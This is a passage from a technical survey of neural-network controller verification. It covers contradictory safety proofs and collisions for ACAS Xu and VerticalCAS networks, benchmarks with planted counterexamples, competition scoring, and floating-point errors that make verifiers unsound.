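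The sweep cannot show which margin is right, and even the larger one excludes some errors that occurred in the test. At ten images per second, a 20-second run contains 200 images. If the margin covers 99.68% of errors and the errors are independent, about half of such runs would include at least one error that exceeds it. Most of these errors would probably do no harm, because the proof allows for the worst permitted error at every moment, but the certificate does not cover them.

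A verdict can also stop changing while it is still wrong. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues estimated the backward tube of a rover by simulating 10,000 runs with random position errors from each grid state. The estimates hardly changed after the first tenth of the runs, but they missed many unsafe states. For some of these states, the Hamilton-Jacobi method produced specific runs that end in a collision. Such collisions require a series of errors that all push the rover the same way, which random errors rarely do.

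An analyst using a sound method can therefore try twenty settings and keep the one that gives a proof, because the nineteen failures don't invalidate it. If the method is unsound, each additional setting is another chance for an unsafe controller to pass. One combination of settings was enough for this to happen with Teuber and colleagues' cruise controller.

A parameter sweep can still expose an unsound setting. If one setting gives "safe" and another leads to a counterexample that an exact calculation confirms for the same model and requirement, then the analysis at the first setting missed some of the model's behavior. If no such conflict appears, the method may be sound, or every setting may miss the same behavior.

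## Case studies: contradictory verdicts on aircraft collision avoidance networks

Between 2019 and 2024, researchers reported both safety proofs and collisions for two families of neural networks designed to keep aircraft apart. The verdicts appear contradictory because they apply to different models. The studies assume different speeds, starting positions and pilot behaviour, and one changes the controller before analysing it.

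Both families of networks derive from ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing. For each combination of distance, speed, direction and previous advisory, a program scores every possible advisory in advance and stores the scores in a table, where the aircraft looks them up in flight. The networks approximate these scores in far less memory.

- **ACAS Xu** is the version for unmanned aircraft and advises horizontal turns. Its 45 networks cover five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the two aircraft are at the same height.
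- **VerticalCAS**, or VCAS, tells a pilot to climb or descend. It has nine possible advisories and nine networks, one for each previous advisory.

All these networks are research prototypes, so a collision in one of these studies is not evidence about equipment in service. The ACAS Xu networks compress an early version of the tables, and Julian and Kochenderfer describe VerticalCAS as a notional example based loosely on an early prototype.

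### ACAS Xu at one pair of speeds

The 90.3% that Clavière and colleagues proved safe applies to a drone flying at 700 feet per second and another aircraft flying at 600. Both fly at the same altitude, so the analysis involves only five of the 45 networks. Its reachable sets cover every moment of the encounter, including the time between commands.

When the other aircraft approached from the front left or front right, the proof succeeded for about 75% of the starting states, compared with 85% to 100% for other directions, and took roughly 50 times as long. Clavière and colleagues suggest that the drone could switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in a state for which the proof failed.

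They did not search for collisions among the unproved starts, but their numbers imply that a few of these starts end in one. Suppose the other aircraft appears 8,000 feet straight ahead and flies directly at the drone. The two close at 1,300 feet per second and would meet after 6.2 seconds. The first command takes effect after one second. Even if the drone then turns at the full 3 degrees per second, it passes about 485 feet from the other aircraft, and anything under 500 feet counts as a collision. No controller could prevent this, so the assumed detection range causes the collision, not the networks. With a range of 8,200 feet, the same turn would keep the aircraft about 514 feet apart.

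### Working backwards from the collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to cover all operating conditions. The drone may fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the other aircraft at up to 1,200. An encounter begins when they are more than 60,760 feet apart, and they may start at different heights, so the analysis involves all 45 networks. It also assumes that the sensors are perfect, the drone obeys at once, and the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed. These assumptions favour the system, so a collision under them would show that it is unsafe.

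Bak and Tran analyse a modified controller, which rounds the state to a grid of positions, speeds and headings before it runs a network. The method works as follows:

1. The program divides the collision states into cells. The first grid has spacings of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. It gives 4 cells for position, 11 and 12 for the two speeds and 240 for the heading. With five possible last commands and two cases for the height (equal or converging), the total is 1,267,200.
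2. For each cell, the program computes the exact set of states one second earlier from which the last command leads into the cell.
3. It runs the networks on every rounded state in this set and keeps only the states in which they would give that command.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with the states it kept. If none are left, no flight of the rounded system ends in that collision cell. If it arrives at a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a flight that begins normally and ends in a collision.
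5. It replays this flight with the original controller, without rounding. If the aircraft collide again, the original system is unsafe. Otherwise the program halves one of the grid spacings and starts again.

Working backwards reduces computation because the program follows only states that lead to a collision. The calculation is also exact for the rounded system, unlike the cell method that Julian and Kochenderfer used for the mountain car.

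The first grid was enough to prove the original system unsafe. On a server with 128 virtual processors, the program usually found a collision in the rounded system in less than a minute, and the original system also collided in the replay.

### A turn that causes a collision

In one of these flights, the drone travels at 114 feet per second and the other aircraft comes from behind at 1,100. They start 61,462 feet apart at the same altitude. If neither turned, they would pass about 4,300 feet from each other.

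Seven seconds into the encounter, the networks command a weak right turn. They keep the drone turning right until its heading has changed by almost 90 degrees, which takes it back into the other aircraft's path. After 61 seconds the two are 254 feet apart.

The system itself causes this collision. Bak and Tran point out that the usual way of evaluating such systems can hide cases like this. Engineers simulate many encounters with and without the system and compare the numbers of near-collisions, so a system can do well even if it causes some collisions.

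Random simulation also finds few collisions. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million encounters under the same ideal assumptions. A batch contained 17 collisions on average when both aircraft were at the same altitude, and 0.07, or about one in 14 batches, when their heights were converging. In all the same-altitude collisions, the other aircraft flew faster than 927 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at only 390. A few seconds before that collision, the command switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the angle to the other aircraft jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, but they are very different inputs to a network, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision.

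### What holds for the rounded system and what for the original

Many of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next assumed a faster drone. For speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe on a grid of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The proof covered 3.7 million cells and took about 32 minutes.

At speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the rounded system was unsafe, but Bak and Tran had to refine the grid before they found a collision in the original system. In that collision, the drone flies at 964 feet per second and reaches the other aircraft's height after 75 seconds. The two are then 498.5 feet apart, which is within the 500-foot collision threshold.

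| Drone's speed (ft/s) | Rounded system | Original system |
|---|---|---|
| 100–1,200 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 950–1,000 | Unsafe | Unsafe, shown with a finer grid |
| 1,000–1,200 | Proved safe at one-second checks | No proof |

Bak and Tran note that the proof in the last row does not apply to the original controller, which does not round its inputs. Rounding inputs in the aircraft's software would usually make control slightly worse, but they consider it attractive for certification because the networks would then behave like a large lookup table, whatever their size and type.

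They also prove that repeated refinement must end with either a safe rounded system or a collision in the original system. The procedure stops at the first grid on which the rounded system is safe, so it can stop before reaching a grid fine enough to reveal a collision in the original.

An earlier proof shows how much the verdict depends on the range of speeds. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved safety for similar but smaller networks that advise horizontal turns. According to Bak and Tran, that analysis fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second and took 227 processor-hours. Bak and Tran repeated the analysis for the larger ACAS Xu networks, with rounding, and obtained a proof in about one minute. The ACAS Xu networks thus have a safety proof with rounding at one pair of speeds, but known collisions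 at others.

### Collisions between two checks

Bak and Tran look for collisions only once a second, when the controller runs. Two aircraft flying head-on at top speed approach each other at 2,400 feet per second. The collision zone has a radius of 500 feet, so it is 1,000 feet across, and the other aircraft crosses it in about 0.4 seconds. Suppose the two are 1,200 feet apart at one check. Half a second later they are in the same place, and at the next check they are 1,200 feet apart again, so neither check registers a collision. If the timing is random, 58% of such direct hits fall between two checks.

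This gap affects the proof for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. At those speeds, every head-on encounter with a moving aircraft closes at more than 1,000 feet per second, fast enough to cross the whole zone between two checks, so the rounded system may have collisions that the proof misses. The collisions that Bak and Tran report are unaffected because each occurs at a check.

Bak and Tran acknowledge this limit and propose enlarging the initial set, as in conservative time discretisation. Their calculation starts from the collision zone, so that zone would have to be enlarged. Any moment in an encounter is at most half a second from the nearest check, and the distance between the aircraft changes by at most 1,200 feet in that time. A zone with a radius of 1,700 feet would therefore catch every collision. But its area is almost 12 times that of the original zone, and many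 harmless passes would count as collisions, so the proof might fail. Checking ten times a second, with the controller still running once a second, would require a radius of only 620 feet.

The 2019 proof for horizontal turns, which Clavière and colleagues criticised for the same reason, has a much smaller gap because the aircraft speeds are low. The distance between the aircraft changes by at most 385 feet per second, so one-second checks could miss an aircraft on a nearly straight path only if it stayed more than about 460 feet away.

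### The VerticalCAS proof

A VerticalCAS network receives the height difference between two aircraft, its own aircraft's climb rate and the time until the two are no longer separated horizontally. At that point, they must be at least 100 feet apart vertically. Julian and Kochenderfer used the same method as for the mountain car to prove that they always are.

They assumed that the other aircraft flies level and divided the possible states into 3.65 million cells. The program Reluplex took 175 processor-hours to find which advisories the networks could give in each cell. The calculation started 40 seconds before the encounter, with any height difference up to 3,000 feet, any climb rate up to 2,500 feet per minute and no advisory in force. It moved forward one second at a time, and at the moment of the encounter no reachable cell came within 100 feet of the other aircraft's height.

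The proof depends on the assumed limits on the pilot's acceleration. Without an advisory, the pilot may accelerate up or down at as much as g/8, where g is the acceleration of gravity. In response to a first advisory, such as "climb at least 1,500 feet per minute", the pilot accelerates at between g/4 and g/3 until the aircraft complies. A strengthened advisory calls for g/3. When Julian and Kochenderfer relaxed the limits to allow accelerations of up to g/2, the reachable set overlapped the collision zone and the proof failed, although this does not show that such a pilot would crash.

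The proof also failed when the pilot could take up to three seconds to react. Julian and Kochenderfer describe how this could lead to a collision:

- An aircraft slightly below the other one receives an advisory to descend, but the pilot keeps climbing for three seconds and ends up above it.
- The system now advises a climb, while the pilot begins to follow the old advisory and descends.
- The aircraft is below the other one again, and the cycle repeats until the two meet.

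The proof succeeded again after a rule was added to prevent the system from reversing its advice more than once. The certificate therefore applies to the networks together with this rule.

### Thousands of unsafe advisories

Also in 2019, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues found thousands of counterexamples in networks of this kind (*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*). For each advisory, they defined the region of states in which the system can safely issue it and approximated the region's curved boundary with straight lines. They then used Reluplex to search outside the region for states in which the network still gives the advisory.

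Both results can be correct because they concern different properties. The proof follows flights from 40 seconds before the encounter, so the networks can act early and may keep the aircraft out of the states where their advice is bad. The search for unsafe advisories considers each state by itself, so a counterexample shows that the network gives bad advice in a certain state, but not that an aircraft starting 40 seconds before the encounter would get there. Each study also trained networks on an invented policy, so the two verdicts may not concern exactly the same networks.

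### N3V's results for level flight

Teuber and colleagues later searched VerticalCAS networks exhaustively with N3V, the tool that had found the cruise controller's unsafe decisions. They checked whether, when the other aircraft flies level, the networks stay within a control envelope for ACAS X that earlier research had proved safe.

| Previous advisory | Verdict | Counterexample regions | Hours |
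|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | None | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | Safe | None | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
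| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one counterexample, the current advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network changes it to a descent at the same rate, and the aircraft collide six seconds later. A different advisory would have prevented the collision.

The number of regions does not measure how likely a collision is, because it also depends on how many linear parts the network has.

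N3V needed an exact solver to reach the safe verdict for "do not climb". With straight-line approximations alone, it found apparent counterexamples, and the exact solver showed that none was real. Teuber and colleagues conclude that the method with linearised safe regions would not have been precise enough to prove this case. That method's counterexamples could in principle include false alarms too, but N3V's exact search shows that networks of this type do give unsafe advice.

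Each of the two safe verdicts also covers only a single network, while the system switches to another network as soon as the advisory changes. A flight can therefore begin under "do not climb" and continue under one of the six unsafe networks. When Teuber and colleagues considered other aircraft that climb or descend, they found counterexamples even for the two networks with safe verdicts.

N3V's unsafe verdicts do not refute the 2019 proof either, because the conditions differ in several ways:

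| | Julian and Kochenderfer | Teuber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and neurons per network | 5 × 20 | 6 × 45 |
| Starting states | 40 seconds before the encounter, no advisory in force | Any state in the envelope's invariant, 6 to 40 seconds before |
| Height difference | Up to 3,000 ft | Up to 8,000 ft |
| Own climb or descent rate | Up to 42 ft/s | Up to 100 ft/s |
| Periods without an advisory | Included | Left out |

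N3V's analysis leaves out the "clear of conflict" advisory, which means the pilot doesn't need to act, so it can't find collisions caused by the system going too long without advising a maneuver. The 2019 proof covers this case, under its own restrictions on the pilot's behavior.

Assumptions about the pilot also decided the VerticalCAS result in the 2025 tool competition. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) instead handles uncertainty about pilots by assigning probabilities to the aircraft's motion, so its guarantee for networks based on VerticalCAS bounds the probability of a collision but does not rule one out. An engineer who used this bound would have to show that real pilots respond to advisories about as often and as strongly as they do in the model.

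## Tests of the tools: planted counterexamples, competitions and rounding errors

The verdicts on the aircraft networks differed because the researchers made different assumptions. Even with the right assumptions and parameters, a certificate can be false if the program that computed it has a bug or rounds a number the wrong way. Most tests for such faults have been on programs that verify a network on its own. Tools for closed loops contain these programs or use the same methods, so the test results matter for vehicles too.

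### Why ordinary benchmarks rarely expose a false certificate

Most verifiers first run an attack, which changes the input step by step in search of a counterexample, an input that makes the network fail. They start the proof only if the attack finds nothing, so a problem with an easy counterexample never tests the part of the program that produces proofs. On hard problems, where no attack succeeds and at most one tool finds a proof, nobody knows the right answer, so a false "safe" verdict looks like a technical advance.

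One benchmark at the 2023 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) used vision transformers, a type of image classifier. No participant found a counterexample, and the tool Marabou reported a proof for every instance. These results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou used (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024, *SoundnessBench*).

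Such errors were hard to notice because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all instances for which an attack found a counterexample, to keep the problems difficult. Those instances would have exposed a false proof.

### Networks trained to hide a counterexample

Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark in which the right answer is known because they put the counterexamples there themselves. The networks sort points into two classes. The verifier has to prove that the network gives the same label to every point in a box around a given point. Zhou and colleagues made each network as follows:

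1. They generated 20 random points with random labels. For ten of them, they chose a second point near a corner of the surrounding box to serve as the counterexample. The other ten stayed ordinary, so that developers couldn't assume every instance was unsafe.
2. They trained the network to give each planted point the wrong label, but only by a small margin, because a large error would be easier for an attack to find.
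3. At the same time, they attacked the network and trained it to resist. Fixing one weakness often reopened an earlier one, so they kept training on the attack points from the latest 300 rounds.
4. They attacked the finished network much harder, with up to 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every instance in which an attack succeeded.

Of 260 planted counterexamples, 206 survived, across 26 networks. In two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the planted points were on average only 0.00026 and 0.00073 away from a correctly classified point, while the boxes extended 0.5 and 0.2 in each direction. A "safe" verdict on any of the 206 instances proves that the verifier is wrong, even though the networks are small and the data are meaningless.

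### Which verifiers passed an unsafe network

Zhou and colleagues gave four verifiers 100 seconds per instance and ran two of them with two settings. The numbers below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Verifier | False "safe" verdicts | Type of network |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting by neuron | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting by input | 7 | Average pooling |
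| NeuralSAT, splitting by neuron | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting by input | 4 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Vision transformers (19), tanh neurons (10) |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | |
| PyRAT | 0 | |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. An average pooling layer slides a window across an image and replaces the values inside it with their mean. The designer chooses the width of the window and how far it moves each time. Both verifiers used a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that these two numbers were equal. For example, a window of width three on the row 0, 0, 0, 3, 3 gives the means 0, 1 and 2 if it moves one place at a time, but only the 0 if it moves three places. When the numbers differed, the library produced wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases.

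Competitions usually check tools by comparing their answers. That check would have failed here, because two well-known verifiers gave the same wrong answer.

The splitting setting affected how often the bug caused a false certificate. A verifier that can't prove a property on its first attempt divides the problem, either by cutting the input box into smaller boxes or by treating the on and off states of a neuron separately. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, NeuralSAT wrongly certified all nine instances when it split by neuron and three when it split by input.

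Nobody has found the cause of Marabou's errors. Its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. The 2024 version made no errors in the test, but it can't process vision transformers, where most of the 2023 errors occurred.

A score of zero is weaker evidence if a tool rarely answers, because a hidden counterexample can't expose an error when the tool runs out of time. On ordinary instances with the simplest convolutional networks, PyRAT proved only 25% safe within the time limit, compared with 45% for α,β-CROWN with neuron splitting.

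### What a wrong answer costs in the competition

VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. If one tool reports "safe" and another reports a violation, the organisers run the network on the reported counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, the "safe" verdict is wrong. Otherwise, the tool that reported the violation loses points.

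A tool therefore loses points for a false "safe" verdict only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. With these scores, a tool gains on average from an unproved "safe" verdict whenever the chance that another tool finds such a counterexample is below one in 16, and that chance is lowest on the hardest problems.

The rules also admit tools that don't aim for proof. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for the highest and lowest values, and answers "safe" if the range it finds contains no violation. This range is an under-approximation, and SobolBox's developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". For one benchmark of 21 instances, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) credits SobolBox with nine "safe" verdicts, one more than any other tool, and records two penalties. NNV and its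 successor n2v also include a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Planted counterexamples don't fully remove the difficulty, because the organisers don't yet score verdicts against known answers. In their reports on 2025 and 2026, they describe doing so as an idea to explore. Under the present rules, a false "safe" verdict on a planted instance would still earn 10 points if no tool found the counterexample.

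### The results of 2026

The 2026 competition included a version of SoundnessBench with two new networks and 60 instances.

| Tool | "Safe" verdicts credited | Counterexamples credited | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

A tool receives a penalty if it issues a false certificate or reports a violation without a valid counterexample. The scores don't distinguish the two errors, so some or all of the nine penalties may be for the second. A new tool called Agate collected 955 penalties in the whole competition, and its developer reports that a late bug had corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out. α,β-CROWN's penalty on SoundnessBench was its only one in the main part of the competition, which had 3,373 instances.

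The planted counterexamples were also much easier to find than in the original study, where most verifiers found almost none. α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. The networks are different, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, so the comparison is not a reliable measure of progress. But a verifier that finds the counterexample never begins the proof, so the instance no longer tests whether its proofs are sound. As attacks improve, designers of such benchmarks will have to find better ways to hide counterexamples.

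Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, has known answers for both safe and unsafe instances. Its designer took 100 logical formulas, half of which have a solution, and turned each into a network that violates its specification if and only if the formula has a solution. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly. CORA answered 99 correctly and was penalized on the other, which has a counterexample.

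The competition reused the vision transformer benchmark from 2023, and again one tool, this time ACT, reported a proof for every instance. ACT answered "safe" on all 200, while α,β-CROWN, in second place, proved 123. On a set of 200 ordinary image-classification problems, ACT proved 35 and α,β-CROWN proved 127, so ACT isn't generally the stronger tool. It received full marks on the transformers because nobody found a counterexample to any of its 200 verdicts. The verdicts may be right, but at least some of them have no independent confirmation, and Marabou's identical result three years earlier was wrong. The benchmark's designers now warn that it may fail to reveal unsound verifiers and recommend SoundnessBench-style tests instead.

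Vibecheck, which came second overall, is unusual because two researchers developed it in about two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code. It received no penalties, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that it is sound, since a tool is penalized for a wrong "safe" verdict only if another tool refutes it.

### Rounding errors

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision, the format most networks use, keeps about seven. Near 100,000,000 it can represent only multiples of 8. The order of operations therefore matters even when adding three numbers:

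- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1
- 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the bracket should be −99,999,999, but the computer rounds it to −100,000,000 and the 1 disappears.

A similar loss could crash the cart from the earlier sections. Suppose its controller computes

u = −1.3x + ((100,000,000 + 0.8x) − 100,000,000).

In exact arithmetic, the large numbers cancel and the formula becomes u = −0.5x, which keeps the cart on the track forever. For a cart between 2 and 4, 0.8x is at most 3.2, which is too small to change the result when the computer adds it to 100,000,000 in single precision. The controller therefore gives u = −1.3x, the faulty formula that can send the cart off the track. A safety proof for the exact formula would be correct, but using it to certify the single-precision controller would be a mistake.

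Trained networks rarely contain such large numbers, and their rounding errors are usually tiny. Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that tiny errors can be enough to make a verifier wrong. They found images that a verifier had barely certified, then searched near the limit for changes that made the network misclassify them when it ran. They also built networks that made another type of verifier return wrong results.

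Rounding outward ensures that each computed range contains the exact result, but not necessarily the result that the deployed network produces. In the cart example, a verifier that first cancels the two large numbers obtains the correct range for −0.5x. That range doesn't contain the −1.3x that the cart's computer produces by adding in a different order. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity make this distinction between exact and deployed outputs in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). They constructed networks that detect the order or precision of the calculation and change their behavior accordingly. Such networks could mislead every verifier they tested.

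One remedy is to verify the program code that runs the network, including its rounding. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), Manino and colleagues tested how well general software verifiers do this, using 912 problems they wrote in C, ranging from single activation functions to complete networks. The verifiers gave wrong verdicts in about 3% of cases. Modelling the rounding therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, because these verifiers have bugs.

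### When a counterexample depends on the computer

Rounding also caused a dispute over scoring in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that some counterexamples violated the specification on one computer but not on another. The organisers published one set of results that counted a counterexample only if it violated the specification with no tolerance when they ran it, and another that allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

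| Tool | Wrong results, exact check | Wrong results, with tolerance | Fall in credited "safe" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 382 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For every tool, the number of additional wrong results equals the number of "safe" verdicts that lost credit. So the tolerance overturned 433 "safe" verdicts, 382 from SobolBox and the other 51 from tools designed to give proofs.

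It is unclear how many of these verdicts were false. Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance changes the property being checked, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another correctly finds a violation of the relaxed one.

For 2026, the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly but allowed its output to miss it by up to 0.0001. A counterexample that relies on this tolerance can't overturn another tool's "safe" verdict, and both tools receive full points. This seems to have happened in a new cruise-control benchmark with 50 instances. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 "safe" verdicts and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. The organisers must therefore have accepted both "safe" and "unsafe" for at least one instance, and they penalised no tool.

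The organisers now check every counterexample with the same version of the same program, running on an ordinary processor. This makes the scores reproducible, but a vehicle with a different chip may still compute a slightly different output.

For a controller with a continuous output, such as a steering angle, adding a margin based on a proven bound can account for rounding error. The ACAS Xu networks need more care because the aircraft follows whichever advisory has the lowest score. If two scores are almost equal, a rounding error can change the advisory from a left turn to a right turn. A sound analysis would have to allow both advisories wherever the scores differ by less than the possible error.

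### Which tools round outward

PyRAT's developers claimed floating-point soundness in both the 2025 and 2026 competitions. In 2025 the claim was general, and the tool ran on a machine without a graphics processor. In 2026 the machine had one, which PyRAT can use to speed up large problems. The developers limited that year's claim to calculations on the main processor, so it doesn't cover any done on the graphics processor.

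The competition entries for α,β-CROWN, CORA and NNV make no such claim. α,β-CROWN runs in single or double precision, depending on its settings. Double precision keeps about 16 significant digits, which makes rounding errors far smaller but doesn't ensure that the computed bounds still contain all the true values.

Among the closed-loop tools, JuliaReach computes the plant's motion with interval arithmetic, which normally rounds outward. The bounds on the network must also be rounded outward.

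### Competitions for closed-loop tools

According to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, ARCH-COMP, the competition for complete control loops, is meant to survey the available tools, so unlike VNN-COMP it doesn't rank them. Each team submits its program in a software container, and all containers run on the same hardware. The code is public, so others can repeat the runs and look up settings that the report doesn't mention.

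The developers choose the settings for their own tools. For JuliaReach, these include an error tolerance and two limits on the length of the polynomials, one for time and one for the state. The report describes some of the choices, such as the number of cells used for the double pendulum. The 12 benchmarks in 2025 were the same as in 2024, so the teams could tune their settings to problems they already knew. Such tuning can make the results look better than an engineer could expect on a new system. In VNN-COMP 2025, by contrast, participants had to fix their parameters before the organisers published the final test problems.

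When two tools disagree, the organisers explain the difference in their report instead of deducting points, as they did in 2025 for the two conflicts involving immrax. They also use Euler's method to define a discrete-time version of each benchmark, but a proof for that version wouldn't by itself cover the continuous plant.

Agreement between closed-loop tools is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tools would be, because they share components. NNV uses CORA for nonlinear plants. CROWN-Reach uses Flow\* for the plant and auto_LiRPA, the library with the pooling bug, for the network. That bug probably never affected the competition, since small controllers that take speeds and angles as input don't need pooling layers. A bug in a more basic part of the library could affect results for such controllers.

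Some VNN-COMP benchmarks come close to testing a control loop. One takes its problems from the taxiing aircraft that ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues analysed, and tests whether the network stays within the error range around each linear formula. In the original study, the verifiers could not determine this for about 80% of the cells. In 2026, nine tools solved all 60 instances and agreed that 59 ranges were wide enough and one was too narrow. This doesn't resolve the remaining cells, because the 60 instances are only a small selection.

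A second benchmark, cersyve, builds the plant's equations and the controller into a single network. The verifier checks whether a set of safe states is an invariant. Three tools solved all 12 instances, half of which have a counterexample. The benchmark tests proof by invariant directly, but the verifier doesn't have to translate the plant into a network or bound the plant's motion.

SoundnessBench and the other VNN-COMP benchmarks don't test the parts that only a closed-loop tool has, so they can't reveal an error in the enlargement between time steps, the remainder of a Taylor model or the merging of reachable sets. A benchmark for these parts would need crashes placed where a faulty calculation would miss them, for example between two samples. Teuber and colleagues' cruise controller served a similar purpose by accident, because N3V had already found its crashes.

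## Ways to check a certificate

Planted counterexamples, like those in SoundnessBench, test a verification program in general. An engineer with a certificate for one controller also needs to know whether that certificate is right. Several checks can help, but none catches all three causes of a false certificate.

| Check | Wrongly encoded question | Model differs from the real system | Bug or rounding error |
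|---|---|---|---|
| Same settings on a controller with a known crash | Yes, if the crash lies in the part left out | No | Sometimes |
| Simulation of the full requirement | Yes, if a run crashes | Only with a better model or the real machine | Yes, if a run crashes |
| Inner approximation | Only if it uses the full requirement | No | Sometimes |
| Automatic choice of settings | No | No | No |
| Proof that a second program checks | Only if the proved statement is the full requirement | No | Yes, for the steps in the proof |

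### A controller that should fail

An analyst can test the settings behind a certificate by using them to verify a controller that has a known crash. The settings must be exactly the same, including every margin and every trimmed set. If the program reports that this controller is safe, the analyst should discard both the settings and the certificate. Teuber and colleagues' experiment worked this way. The settings that certified the retrained cruise controller also certified the original one, which had a known crash.

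The crash must begin in the region that the check covers, which remains uncertain for the cruise controller.

The bad controller should also be only slightly unsafe. Suppose an analyst trims the cart's starting interval from [2, 4] to [2.7, 3.3] and tests the settings on the controller u = −1.5x. The cart ends in [−1.65, −1.35] and the proof fails, as it should, so the settings look sound. With u = −1.3x, the program returns "safe" even though a cart that starts at 4 leaves the track. This wrong result exposes the trimming. Analysts can make such controllers by gradually weakening a good one until it first causes a crash, or by saving unsafe versions produced during training. Each controller requires another run of the analysis.

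Another check is to simulate the certified controller and look for crashes. The runs should start from the whole original starting set, not from the set that the program checked, and the search should include failures between samples. Random runs mostly find common failures. At the collision rate that Bak and Tran found for aircraft at the same altitude, 10,000 random encounters would have an 89% chance of including no collision.

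A false certificate can pass both checks. For example, a program that evaluates the network only at multiples of 0.5 correctly rejects u = −1.3x, because it finds the crash from x = 4, but it still certifies the cart with the training fault, whose command drops to −4 at x = 2.3. If the command falls and recovers in straight lines, about 2.5% of starting positions lead to a crash, and 20 random simulations have about a 60% chance of missing all of them. Ten thousand simulations would almost certainly find this fault but would probably miss one a thousand times narrower.

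### Inner approximation

RINO, a tool by Goubault and Putot, computes an under-approximation (inner set) of the reachable states as well as the usual over-approximation (outer set). An unsafe state in the inner set proves that any certificate for the system is false.

RINO computes both sets from bounds on how much the later state changes per unit change in the starting state. Suppose the cart's controller is u = −x − 0.1x², so that a cart starting at x is at −0.1x² one second later. For starts in [2, 4], the slope of this formula has a magnitude between 0.4 and 0.8. A cart that starts at the midpoint, 3, moves to −0.9, and the farthest starts are 1 metre from the midpoint.

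- **Outer set.** The result can differ from −0.9 by at most 0.8, so it lies in [−1.7, −0.1].
- **Inner set.** The result must move at least 0.4 away from −0.9 in each direction. Since it changes continuously with the start, every value in [−1.3, −0.5] occurs.

The true set is [−1.6, −0.4]. The outer set shows only that carts might leave the track, but the inner set proves that some do.

A real control loop usually has no simple formula for the later state, so RINO uses Taylor polynomials and zonotopes to enclose both the plant's motion and the derivatives with respect to the starting state. Each enclosure adds uncertainty, which shrinks the inner set. If the midpoint's result were known only to within 0.3, the inner set would shrink to [−1, −0.8]. With an uncertainty above 0.4, it would be empty.

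An empty inner set is common and is not evidence of safety. In 5 of Goubault and Putot's 14 test cases, RINO produced no inner range for any variable at the end of the run. It did better on the benchmark B1, where a network controls a plant with two variables and the first must never exceed 1. The inner and outer sets both crossed this limit, so the property is false. At the end of that run, the first variable's inner range was a quarter as wide as its outer range. When Goubault and Putot shortened the time step from 0.05 to 0.01, the outer range almost doubled in width and the inner range disappeared.

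They also compared RINO with Verisig 2.0 and ReachNN\*, which compute only outer sets.

| | Verisig 2.0 | ReachNN\* |
|---|---|---|
| Running time compared with RINO | 39 to 501 times as long | 9 to 215 times as long |
| Width of the final ranges compared with RINO | 60% to 288% | 97% to 1,437% |
| Cases without a result | None of 12 | 3 of 12 |

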